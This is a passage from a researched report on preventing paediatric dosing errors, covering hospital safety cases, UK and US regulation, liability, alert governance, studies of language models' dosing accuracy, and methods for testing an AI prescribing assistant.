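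The organisation records each risk in a hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires manufacturers to track every hazard in their log from discovery through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, and to give each update a date or version number. For dalteparin, one hazard might be that a doctor picks an adult syringe for a child and leaves the adult dose in the order. The entry would describe the possible harm, the controls (such as hiding adult products on children's wards), who is responsible for them and how they performed in tests.

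The safety case is the argument, based on this log, that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. HSIB looked at how Britain's nuclear regulator assesses safety cases, which consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A hospital might claim that doctors on its children's ward cannot order a tenfold overdose of dalteparin. It could argue that a hard stop blocks any dose above a set number of units per kilogram. For evidence, staff could test the stop by trying to order 15,000 units for a test patient weighing 15.2 kg.

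The tester should then repeat the order with no weight on record, as in Felicity's case. The system can't apply a per-kilogram limit without a weight, so the claim would be false unless the system also blocked the order until someone entered the weight.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains why both need revising. Participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 said that the standards did not adequately cover AI or monitoring after installation, and that enforcement was too weak. NHS England consulted on changes from 29 June to 11 September 2026, with the 2018 versions still in force.

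HSIB and NHS England both describe the standards as mandatory, but the law only requires health organisations to "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Since July 2025, the law has allowed information standards to impose that stronger duty, and since February 2026 it has allowed them to extend it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the two standards.

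### From adult wards to a children's ward

When Felicity's hospital introduced electronic prescribing for adults in 2012, it had three trained clinical safety officers and carried out the assessment that the standard for hospitals requires. It should have done another before extending the system to children in May 2019, because the new patients changed how staff would use it. HSIB could not determine whether the hospital did this second assessment.

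Felicity's hospital had reasons to expect electronic prescribing to be an improvement. Its children's doctors had reported errors with paper prescriptions, and another hospital with the same software had found electronic ones clearer. Felicity's hospital copied the other hospital's settings, but it still needed to test them on its own ward because settings that work in one hospital may be unsafe in another with different products, staff and working practices.

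HSIB also reviewed the manufacturer's safety case for an earlier version of the software. The manufacturer had concluded that the release posed no unacceptable risk to patients if customers used it as specified. It expected customers to test their local settings, including whether users in each role, such as paediatrics, saw the right list of drugs. This test could have shown that the children's doctors were seeing adult dalteparin syringes. However, a manufacturer told HSIB that customers decide whether to follow its testing advice, so the safety case's conclusion depended on tests that a hospital might never carry out.

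Other hospitals had similar gaps. One had only the manufacturer's original safety case for adult prescribing, which didn't cover the hospital's own changes to the system or its use for children. Several others pointed HSIB to their risk registers instead of a safety case. A register can list a tenfold overdose as a risk without any evidence that the hospital's controls would prevent it.

The nuclear regulator is stricter about equipment adapted beyond its original purpose. It expects a full demonstration that the equipment is still safe, including tests with users in several situations. For a prescribing system, that would mean asking doctors from the children's ward to order drugs for test patients of very different weights before it went live.

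### What happened to HSIB's five recommendations

HSIB made five recommendations and published the replies it received in April and May 2022.

| Recipient | Recommendation | Reply in 2022 | Later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH) | Identify good practice for discussing medicines on children's ward rounds | Planned to publish guidance by January 2023, after seeking consensus among specialists and parents | Published a ward-round guideline |
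| National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder | Assess the need for research on second checks | Would consider inviting funding bids in late 2022 | HSIB lists none |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Advise makers of prescribing systems on medical-device law | Planned to identify suppliers and review the status of their products | Issued a safety update in January 2023 and worked with manufacturers on error reporting |
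| NHS Digital and NHSX, then the health service's technology bodies | Promote safety cases and clinical safety officers | Accepted, and began updating training | NHS England, which absorbed both, is reviewing the standards |
| Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals | Consider including compliance with the hospital standard in its regulation | Agreed to consider it by summer 2022 | HSIB lists none |

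Most of the replies promised guidance, training or further consideration. None would have required a hospital to set a dose limit for dalteparin. This fits RCPCH's 2026 conclusion that nothing had materially changed for frontline prescribers.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) told the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) that the root cause lay in the design and licensing of the software, which CQC does not regulate. That explanation is incomplete, because the hospital controlled the setting for the missing dose limit, and CQC inspects hospitals. Participants in NHS England's 2025 focus groups were still asking for closer links between the safety standards and inspections.

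Medical-device law can also improve software. MHRA told HSIB that the system in Felicity's hospital was probably a Class I device, the lowest-risk class. Device manufacturers must give users adequate information, including any specific instructions for use with children. They must also learn from how people use their products, and MHRA's examples include finding out why users ignore a safety feature. A manufacturer following that advice would have asked why doctors didn't use the dose calculator.

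The rules for AI devices are likely to become stricter. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that a UK commission received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and that 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation was sufficient. The respondents chose to take part, so their views may not represent those of clinicians or the public.

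The commission published its recommendations in September 2026. They include stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to the government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. The government plans to rely less on one-off approvals and to monitor AI devices throughout their use. That would suit prescribing software, because hospitals keep changing its settings after they buy it.

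### When prescribing software is a medical device in the US

American law treats software that supports diagnosis or treatment as a medical device unless it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US regulator reissued on 29 January, explains how it interprets them. To avoid regulation as a device, the software must:

- not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces;
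- use medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines;
- support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement;
- let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA gives no example of a children's dose calculator or a dose-range alert, so their status is open to interpretation. Its examples of software that can meet the criteria include warnings about drug interactions and duplicate orders. A dose-range alert that shows the child's weight, the dose limit and its source is similar and would probably qualify.

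A calculator is harder to classify. It usually produces one dose, and the FDA says software that gives a specific treatment output fails the third criterion. However, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A paracetamol calculator that shows 25 kg × 15 mg/kg = 375 mg might qualify. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cautions that the FDA has changed its enforcement policy but not its interpretation of the law. A later administration could therefore enforce the rules more strictly.

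The same dose calculation may fall under different rules in an emergency. The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The agency also warns that urgency makes automation bias worse. By that reasoning, an app that calculates adrenaline doses during a cardiac arrest would be a device, even if its formula were as simple as the one for paracetamol.

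Software for patients and carers also falls outside the exemption. The FDA's examples of devices include a calculator that helps people with diabetes choose an insulin dose. An app that tells parents how much paracetamol to give would fail the third criterion for the same reason, though the FDA may treat it leniently under other policies.

The guidance determines which software the FDA regulates. It does not cover whether hospitals should weigh children in kilograms or what dose limits they should set. Professional bodies advise hospitals to use kilograms but cannot enforce this, and many US hospitals have not followed the advice.

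### Who is liable for a wrong dose

When software contributes to a harmful dose, the prescriber, the hospital and the manufacturer could all bear some responsibility. The law on how to divide it is unsettled, especially for AI. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) analyses the problem with particular attention to children, but it is a theoretical proposal based on invented cases, so it does not show how courts have ruled.

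Xu writes that under current law, a doctor who approves a wrong recommendation bears the main liability for failing to verify it. Under US courts' "learned intermediary" doctrine, developed for drugs, a manufacturer's duty is to warn the doctor rather than the patient. This assumes that the doctor can judge the risk. Xu argues that the assumption is weak for language models, because they can generate convincing but false justifications that a busy doctor will struggle to detect.

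In one of the invented cases, a 6-month-old baby weighing 7 kg has a urinary infection and early kidney impairment. A language model recommends an adult-style fixed dose of the antibiotic gentamicin and cites a children's dosing table that does not exist. The doctor, short of time, approves a dose several times too large, and the overdose harms the baby's hearing and kidneys.

Xu would make liability depend on how far a system acts without meaningful human review. When a doctor must approve each recommendation, the developer would share liability if the advice was wrong and could cause material harm, the software presented false evidence for it, and the doctor could not realistically have checked. For systems that work with little human review, Xu proposes strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence.

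The third condition is hard to apply to the gentamicin case. A doctor who knows that the baby weighs 7 kg can look up the dose and multiply without understanding how the model works, so checking a dose is often easier than checking a diagnosis. But if the hospital leaves the doctor too little time for each order, the doctor may be unable to check the dose in practice, and the hospital should share the blame.

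The second condition could also treat identical injuries differently. Suppose two models recommend the same overdose and the children suffer the same injury, but only one model invents a source for the dose. Only that model's developer might have to share liability under this test. Developers would have a stronger incentive to prevent false citations than to prevent wrong doses.

Xu suggests several factors for judging whether clinicians really review the software's output, including how often they accept it. In another invented case, clinicians accept 99% of a mental health chatbot's "low-risk" ratings. For dosing, acceptance rates need careful interpretation, because if 0.54% of proposed doses were wrong, as in the orders that Stultz and colleagues studied, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.46% of them. A hospital could learn more by inserting known errors into test orders and counting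 how many its reviewers catch.

If a doctor overrides a correct alert, the hospital's log will show that the warning appeared, which could help a family argue that the doctor was negligent. But an override alone is weak evidence of negligence, since many overrides are appropriate. The log would be more useful if it also recorded the doctor's reason and how many irrelevant alerts the doctor had seen that day.

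A hospital that changes the software may take on more of the liability. Xu notes that local changes to an AI system could break the chain of responsibility leading back to its manufacturer. Liability is also in question when a hospital using ordinary prescribing software sets a dose limit too high or leaves it out.

Liability law also differs between countries. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, while in many US states it is unclear whether software is a product. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* explains that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a person or an organisation must answer for the harm. The law firm wrote in 2026 that a UK legal taskforce would soon publish a statement on liability for AI harms.

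The people who feel to blame for an error may also not be the ones who are legally liable for it. HSIB found that nurses saw themselves as the last barrier against a wrong dose and felt accountable for Felicity's overdose, although they had no control over the software's missing dose limit.

### Evidence that governance reduces harm

There is almost no trial evidence that safety cases, clinical safety officers or alert committees reduce injuries. The indirect evidence mainly shows that regular reviews and tests can find faults.

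*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Between January and June 2023, 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A hospital with limited staff could therefore remove many interruptions by fixing a few alerts.

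A panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff discussed why people ignored the worst alerts. The most frequent alert, which appeared about 303,000 times, prompted doctors to verify a patient's existing medicines. Staff took no action 99% of the time. The alert often appeared because a doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacist finished checking it. Better timing could fix that without removing the check.

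Of the eight alerts with persistently high override numbers, the panel linked four to regulatory requirements. These four together appeared about 391,000 times in six months, and staff overrode them 86% to 96% of the time. A regulator that requests another alert should therefore also ask how often staff will see it and whether they will act on it.

Alerts can fail even when nobody changes the software. Overrides of a warning about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, but the technical team found no error in the warning's logic and no recent change to it. The hospital had ended universal masking around that time, which was one of several factors behind the rise. Dose limits can also become outdated when a guideline changes or a pharmacy starts stocking a different strength.

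The Mayo review did not focus on children's doses and excluded drug-interaction and allergy alerts. It measured how often staff overrode alerts, not whether patients were harmed less.

Hospitals can test dose limits more directly by entering dangerous orders for imaginary patients. Such orders revealed missing warnings at some of the hospitals HSIB visited. HSIB also cites a 2010 study by Metzger and colleagues as evidence that simulation test results vary with local settings.

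Such a test can reveal a missing limit in minutes, before it endangers a child. The tests should also include correct orders, because a system that blocked every order would catch every overdose. Hospitals need to repeat the tests after software updates and changes to drug lists or dose limits. A successful test shows that a warning appears, but not whether doctors will act on it.

A trial comparing governance arrangements would have to assign whole hospitals to each one, which makes harm very hard to measure. The 101,000 orders per group calculated from the Boston study would not be enough, because orders from the same hospital resemble each other. If each hospital contributed 10,000 orders and the correlation between orders within a hospital were only 0.001, each group would need about 11 times as many orders, or 1.1 million from about 111 hospitals.

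Counting failed safeguards would be more practical than counting injuries. If a testing programme cut the share of hospitals whose systems accept a particular fatal test dose from half to a quarter, a trial would need about 55 hospitals in each group to detect the change. Each hospital would need to enter only one test order, although more orders would reveal more faults. Such a trial could show whether governance improves dose limits, but not whether better limits reduce injuries.

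## How well language models calculate and check children's doses

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can read a child's notes and propose a dose within seconds. Zhu, Bian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* that clinical governance, mandatory human oversight and automated high-risk alerts are essential for such tools, because children's doses depend on precise calculations. Hospitals already use the same safeguards with ordinary prescribing software, so the recommendation is reasonable, but the paper's results provide little evidence for or against it.

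The researchers tested 12 models released between June 2024 and August 2025. Qwen3-235B-A22B (April 2025) scored highest on single-answer exam questions, with over 90% on those at trainee-doctor level and 88.75% on those at senior-doctor level. On more than 200 real cases, DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) had the highest average score, 0.58 out of 1. Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) answered 92% of the ethics and safety questions correctly. The paper gives no score for dosing and does not compare models with and without an alert or a human reviewer. For the claim, it cites a general 2019 article on AI in medicine, which predates all 12 models.

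A wrong dose would hardly have lowered the case scores anyway. Coverage of key points made up 70% of each score, and similarity in meaning to a reference answer made up the other 30%. An answer that named the right drug at ten times the right dose could lose one key point and keep most of its other marks.

Dosing involves at least three tasks that need separate tests. Calculating a stated dose takes only arithmetic, because the question supplies the weight, the dose per kilogram and the strength of the product. Choosing the dose rule means working out which dose per kilogram suits a child's age, illness and kidney function. Spotting errors means judging prescriptions that someone else wrote, without flagging the correct ones. A high score on one task is weak evidence of skill at the others. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 100% on arithmetic in one study and 77% on spotting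 errors in another.

### Calculating a stated dose

In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine questions to 101 nurses from children's and newborn units and to three language models between June and August 2024. In one question, a 10 kg child needs the painkiller dipyrone at 10 mg/kg, from a bottle containing 1.25 g per 5 mL. The child should get 100 mg, and the liquid contains 250 mg/mL, so the answer is 0.4 mL.

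| | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 93.1% | 1,621 seconds |
| ChatGPT-4o | 100% | 26 seconds |
| Claude (the paper gives both 3.0 and 3.5 as the version) | 100% | 75 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 16 seconds |

The times are not a fair comparison. The nurses averaged 27 minutes, but the standard deviation was more than five times as large, so a few extremely long times must have inflated the average. Some nurses probably left the online questionnaire open while they did something else.

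Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download, gave wrong answers to three questions that 91% to 98% of the nurses answered correctly. It correctly answered the question the nurses found hardest, which only 83% of them got right. A nurse who checks a model's work most carefully when the calculation looks difficult could therefore miss its mistakes.

The perfect scores show that two models from 2024 could do this kind of arithmetic, but nine questions are too few to show how reliably. A model that gets 28% of such questions wrong would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of answering all nine correctly. The questions also supplied every number, so they did not test whether the models could spot a doubtful weight or look up a dose. Zhu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that language models can help reduce dosing errors in children, but it was a written test with no patients.

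### Choosing the dose rule

Models do much worse when they have to supply the dose themselves. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots for antibiotic doses for three imaginary patients with kidney failure. Two were children on continuous dialysis, an 11-year-old weighing 35 kg and a 2-year-old weighing 10 kg. Six researchers each gave the cases to the chatbots between July and September 2025, mostly using free versions, and compared the replies with doses the team had agreed on from the literature.

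The chatbots' average agreement with those doses was 63%. OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians built on medical literature, had the highest agreement, at 94%. Agreement was 69% each for Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and a version of Claude Sonnet, 50% for ChatGPT with GPT-5, and 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures include the third patient, who was an adult.

Some of the disagreement is about which answer is correct. With Lexicomp, a standard drug reference, as the answer key, Claude's agreement fell from 69% to 28% and OpenEvidence's from 94% to 72%. There is little evidence on doses for patients like these, and experts often give a range. The scores are a better guide to how the models handle the hardest cases in a children's hospital than to how they handle a routine order for paracetamol.

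One of Claude's replies about the 2-year-old contained two errors. It recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day as a continuous infusion, or 32 to 40 mg/kg, when the team's figure was 80 to 120 mg/kg. It then gave the hourly rate as 13 to 17 mg/kg, although the correct conversion is 1.3 to 1.7 mg/kg. A nurse following the daily total would have given at most half the team's dose, while one following the hourly rate would have given more than 300 mg/kg a day, about three times the top of the team's range. The reply's plausible equations could make a hurried reader less likely to notice either error.

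Newer models still miss patient information that should change a prescription. *RxEval*, a 2026 test of medication recommendations, describes typical failures by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some, the model ignored an allergy or a current drug that was plainly stated in the record. In others, it failed to infer from blood results that the patient's kidneys were impaired and the prescription needed adjusting. A child in kidney failure could then get a dose correctly calculated for a child with healthy kidneys.

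A model may give a wrong dose because it does not know the dosing rule or because it misapplies a rule it knows. To distinguish these causes, *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tests eight models, including GPT-5.6-terra, on questions about over-the-counter drugs, both with and without a sheet of dosing facts for the product. If the sheet removes the errors, a hospital could fix the problem by connecting the model to its own dosing reference.

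### Spotting an error in a prescription

*Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI tools in August 2025 on 60 children's cases written for the study. Each tool received every case in English and in Arabic. Half the cases contained one medication error, which was a wrong dose in 12 cases, a wrong frequency in 8 and a wrong drug in 10.

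| Tool | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Arabic | Errors missed in English (of 30) | False alarms in English (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot (upgraded to GPT-5 that month) | 86.7% | 85.0% | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 81.7% | 75.0% | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 76.7% | 78.3% | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3 | 11 |

Overall accuracy ranged from 73.3% to 86.7%. The paper also gives a range of 53.3% to 93.3%, which makes the tools look more erratic than they were. Those figures come from groups of 15 cases in a single specialty, where one case changes the score by almost seven percentage points. GPT-5 had the lowest score, on respiratory cases in Arabic, and tied for the highest, on neurology cases in English.

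All four tools were correct in both languages on 23 of the 60 cases. If the eight answers to each case had been independent, this would have happened in only about nine cases (15%, the product of the eight accuracy rates). The tools therefore tended to fail on the same cases, although Abu-Farha and colleagues take the result as a sign of limited agreement. Part of the reason is that Copilot and GPT-5 shared an underlying model. A hospital that used one chatbot to check another would catch fewer errors than their separate scores suggest, as it would with two nurses who tend to miss the same errors.

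False alarms are the bigger obstacle to using these tools on a ward. Copilot made the fewest mistakes overall but wrongly flagged 23% of correct prescriptions, whereas the ordinary dose alerts at the hospital Stultz and colleagues studied wrongly flagged under 4%. At Copilot's rates, the hospital would have had about 11,000 false alarms in a month instead of nearly 1,800, and only about 2% of the warnings would have been right. The test included only 30 correct prescriptions, so Copilot's actual false-alarm rate could be as low as 10%, but even that would more than double the hospital's false alarms.

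Some false alarms were about ordinary doses. For example, a 3-year-old weighing 14 kg was prescribed 150 mg of clindamycin every eight hours for a skin infection. That is 10.7 mg/kg a dose, close to the 10 mg/kg in the corrected prescription for the toddler in Bokser's case. Only three of the eight responses classified the 3-year-old's prescription as error-free.

The answer key is also open to question. One of the specialists who reviewed the cases objected that a dose exceeded the 500 mg maximum, but the researchers considered the dose acceptable and left it unchanged. A model could have lost a mark for raising the same objection.

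The cases were also simpler than real ones, as each gave complete information and contained at most one error. Abu-Farha and colleagues contrast their results with those of an earlier study of prescriptions containing several errors. Accuracy in that study ranged from 16% for a Gemini Flash model to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the models also had to correct the errors, so the number of errors alone doesn't explain the difference.

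### Adult patients and exam questions

The best evidence from real records concerns adults. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, reviewed the records of 277 adults in north-west England, and a clinician then marked its findings. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who did not. But its review was fully correct for only 46.9% of patients, meaning that it either identified every problem and proposed the right response or correctly found nothing to change.

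The researchers identified five kinds of failure, none of which was arithmetic. Of 178 failures, 25 (14%) were factual, such as an error about what a tablet contains. In the other 153, the model failed to account for the patient or for how care works. In one case, a woman was taking ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet. The model treated the second tablet as a duplicate and advised stopping it, although she needed both for her 3.75 mg dose. It could make the same mistake on a children's ward, where staff also combine different strengths of a drug.

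The model may have failed partly because it saw coded records but no free-text notes. The clinician saw the model's answer before judging each case, which probably raised the agreement between them. The clinician estimated that about 92% of the failures would have caused at most mild harm if staff had followed the advice. That estimate does not apply to children's hospitals, because reviews of long-term medicines for adults seldom involve drugs that can injure a patient within minutes.

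*Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 27 hospital pharmacists in China on 100 questions from training textbooks. On questions with one right answer, Grok-4 (July 2025) scored 94.1%, while averages by pharmacist grade ranged from 83.3% to 90.2%. On written answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) averaged 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the pharmacists.

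The pharmacists took the test without the reference books they would normally use to check a dose. On the ten questions with several right answers, they got only 20% to 23% fully correct. People who review prescriptions for a living are unlikely to be wrong that often at work, so the format probably tested exam technique as much as pharmacy knowledge.

Children's medicine was one of more than a dozen fields in the question bank, but the paper reports no separate score for it. "Inappropriate dosing regimen", one of 14 error types, combined errors in dose, frequency and length of treatment. The results therefore can't show whether a model missed a wrong dose because it got the arithmetic wrong or because it misinterpreted the patient's details.

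Some evidence suggests that a model can help when a clinician stays in charge. Normand and colleagues cite a trial of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a tool based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' decisions. Clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, but the outcomes patients reported did not differ significantly between the two groups.

### Different answers to the same question

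Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can give two doctors different doses for the same child, because chatbots normally generate their replies with some randomness. When Abu-Farha and colleagues repeated their test after two weeks, the four tools gave the same verdict as before in 70% to 90% of cases.

The variation was larger when the chatbots had to choose a dose. Hambrick and colleagues gave each chatbot the same case three times. On average, ChatGPT's highest daily dose for a patient was 5.7 times its lowest, and OpenEvidence's was 1.5 times. In the most extreme case, the highest was 11 times the lowest. A doctor who asked only once would not have seen this variation, and ChatGPT's answers never included a warning that they might be wrong. Claude's answers always included one, but its doses agreed with the literature no more often than those of Copilot, which almost never gave such a warning.

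All the models in these studies have successors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 more recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model must answer each variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models were GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon. They got 96% to 98% of single answers right but passed an average of 86% of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most groups, at 92.4%.

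If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass 0.97^16 = 61% of the groups. The real figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Taking the most common of three answers would help with occasional slips but not with those questions, since the model would give the same kind of wrong answer each time.

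The test isn't medical, and the researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so its error rates don't apply directly to prescriptions. The differences between tasks are more informative, as the same five models passed 92.5% to 98.3% of the groups on mathematics and following rules, but 69.9% to 90.2% of those on interpreting images. A model is therefore probably more reliable with a typed weight than with a photograph of a drug chart or pump display.

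A model's reliability also depends on its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5% of the mathematics groups at high reasoning effort, where it worked through more steps before answering, and 55.1% at low effort. A hospital that switched to a faster, cheaper setting would have a much less reliable tool, even though the model's name stayed the same.

### Why a formula should do the multiplication

A model can extract the weight, drug and illness from the notes and pass them to software that does the arithmetic with the usual fixed formula, including the adult maximum dose.

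Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) divided the work similarly in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*. They trained three small models (LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) to pick the right medical calculator, extract the numbers and write a short program, which a computer then ran. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. These models were old and weak at calculation, so the best current models would probably gain much less.

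A correct formula adds no wrong doses at the multiplication step, so even a very accurate model has little to offer there. A model that multiplied correctly 99.9% of the time would still produce one wrong dose in every 1,000 orders, which is nearly a fifth of the rate of wrong doses from all causes in the hospital that Stultz and colleagues studied.

A formula is also much easier to test than a language model. There are fewer than 1,000 possible weights between 0.5 kg and 100 kg in steps of 0.1 kg, so a computer could check every weight with each of the 2,300 dosing rules in Duke's system in about 2.3 million calculations. Nobody can test a language model on every way a doctor might write a note. Because a fixed formula can be tested in advance, it is also safer than a program the model writes anew for each child, which the computer will run even if its formula is wrong.

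But a mistake in a fixed formula affects every child whose dose is calculated with it until someone finds the mistake. Some treatments, such as a steroid dose that falls each week, also do not fit a simple formula. A hospital could add a tested formula for each of these treatments or leave them to a pharmacist.

The formula prevents multiplication errors and misplaced decimal points in the calculation, but it does not check the numbers the model supplies. The table shows what would happen to the 25 kg child who should get 375 mg of paracetamol.

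| Model's mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Takes last year's weight, 20 kg, from an old letter | 300 mg, which is 20% too low |
| Reads 55 pounds as 55 kg | 825 mg, still below the adult maximum |
| Enters the daily 60 mg/kg as a single dose | 1,500 mg, which the adult maximum cuts to 1,000 mg |
| Overlooks a dose the child had an hour ago | 375 mg, the right amount at the wrong time |

Choosing the wrong rule can be as serious as an arithmetic error. If the model applied Duke's meningitis rule for ampicillin to a child having a liver transplant, it would double the dose even if its arithmetic were correct.

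These are mistakes of reading and judgement, like most of those in the studies of real records and difficult cases. Reviewers should therefore focus on what goes into the formula. The software could show them each value beside the line in the notes it came from, such as "25 kg, weighed today", along with the dosing rule and its source. A nurse could then check the weight against the child, and a pharmacist could check the rule against the illness and the blood results. If the screen showed only "375 mg", the reviewer would have to search the notes to find out how old the weight was.

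## Testing an AI prescribing assistant

High scores on written questions do not show that an AI system is safe on a children's ward. Normand and colleagues cite a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in healthcare used real patient data. Another review they cite found only one study that had tested AI for medication safety in a real clinical setting. A hospital that wants an AI prescribing assistant will therefore have to collect most of the safety evidence itself or require the supplier to do so.

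Suppose the assistant reads a child's notes, chooses a dosing rule and passes the numbers to a fixed formula, and a doctor approves each order. A hospital can test the assistant in steps, starting with those that put no child at risk.

### Defining the task and scoring the errors

The hospital first writes down what the assistant may do, for which children and with which drugs. This definition should be specific enough to test, such as "proposes the first dose of 20 named drugs for children over three months old on general wards" rather than "helps with prescribing". It should also list the cases that the assistant must refer to a person, such as a child with failing kidneys or no recent weight. It should name the model's version and settings, since a change to either can make the tool less reliable.

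The hospital then decides how to score errors before it sees any results. A simple count is misleading because most errors are mild. Westbrook and colleagues rated the 1,399 errors on paper charts in the Sydney trial by the harm they could have caused. For 1,046 of them, the worst likely outcome was minimal harm or temporary harm that needed only monitoring. Another 299 could have caused temporary harm that needed treatment, 48 could have caused permanent harm, and six could have caused death. An assistant that prevented only those 1,046 would cut the count by 75% but prevent none of the more serious errors.

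Reviewers can measure the size of a dosing error by dividing the proposed dose by the correct one, so that 10 means a tenfold overdose and 0.1 a tenfold underdose. They should report how many doses fall into each range, such as within 10% of the correct dose, up to double it and more than five times it. An average would hide errors, because ratios of 1.5 for one child and 0.5 for another average to 1, the ratio for a correct dose. Reviewers should report results for high-risk medicines, such as heparin, separately.

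Referrals need a score too. An assistant that refers every child to a doctor makes no dosing errors, but it is useless.

### Planting known slips

The cheapest way to test an assistant is to give it invented orders that contain known errors. These can include a weight in pounds entered as kilograms, a daily total entered as a single dose, a misplaced decimal point, an outdated weight taken from last year's letter, and a repeat of a dose that another ward gave an hour earlier. Each order needs a matching version without the error, so that the test also measures false alarms. Staff should run each order several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same order. They should also keep the orders secret from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the product to pass.

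The number of orders depends on how small a failure rate the hospital wants to rule out. If the assistant misses a slip with probability p, the chance that it misses none in n orders is:

(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of errors in which pounds are entered as kilograms, the hospital needs to test it on about 300 orders containing that error, and the assistant has to catch every one. Testing ten kinds of error this way takes about 3,000 orders, which software can run overnight.

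Planted orders are efficient because every one tests the safeguard. Suppose staff confuse pounds and kilograms in one real order in 2,000, and the assistant misses at most 1% of these slips. At most one order in 200,000 then contains a slip that the assistant misses. The hospital would need 600,000 ordinary orders without a failure to show the same thing. But planted orders only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of.

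### Running silently beside normal care

Next, the assistant reads real records and proposes doses while doctors prescribe as usual without seeing its proposals. This tests it on contradictory notes, missing weights and unusual children, and its mistakes cannot affect any child's treatment.

Doctors' own orders are a poor standard for judging an AI assistant's answers, because many errors in them go unnoticed. In Sydney, according to the records, staff detected only 9.3% of errors when orders were on paper and 17.3% a year after the switch to software. Clinicians' later actions are not a reliable guide either. In the adult records that Normand and colleagues studied, patients' medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews that recorded a problem and after 30.2% of reviews that recorded none.

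Independent pharmacists should judge every order where the doctor's dose and the assistant's dose differ, without knowing which dose was the assistant's. They should also judge a random sample of orders where the doses agree, because both doses may be based on the same wrong weight.

A random sample would contain few of the riskiest patients. Normand and colleagues drew their sample from 200,000 adults, of whom 8,326 had a warning sign for unsafe prescribing, so 300 random patients would have included about 12 of them. The researchers deliberately selected 100. A children's hospital could do the same with newborns, children on opioids and children with kidney failure, then adjust the overall error rate for the extra cases.

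The silent test also needs an exception. If the assistant proposes a tenth of the dose the doctor ordered, the doctor may have made a tenfold error. A pharmacist should see the largest disagreements immediately and phone the ward if a child is in danger.

### How many clean orders are enough

The Sydney reviewers judged that six of 9,635 paper orders, or one in 1,606, contained potentially fatal errors. By the 3 ÷ n rule, an assistant would have to write about 4,800 orders without such an error to show a lower rate.

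An assistant that made potentially fatal errors at half the paper rate could easily fail that test, because it would average 1.5 such errors in 4,800 orders and have only a 22% chance of making none. The hospital can allow for chance by planning a longer test and deciding in advance how many such errors it will accept.

| Potentially fatal errors | 95% upper bound on the rate | Orders needed to show a rate below one in 1,606 |
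|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | about 4,800 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | about 7,600 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | about 10,100 |

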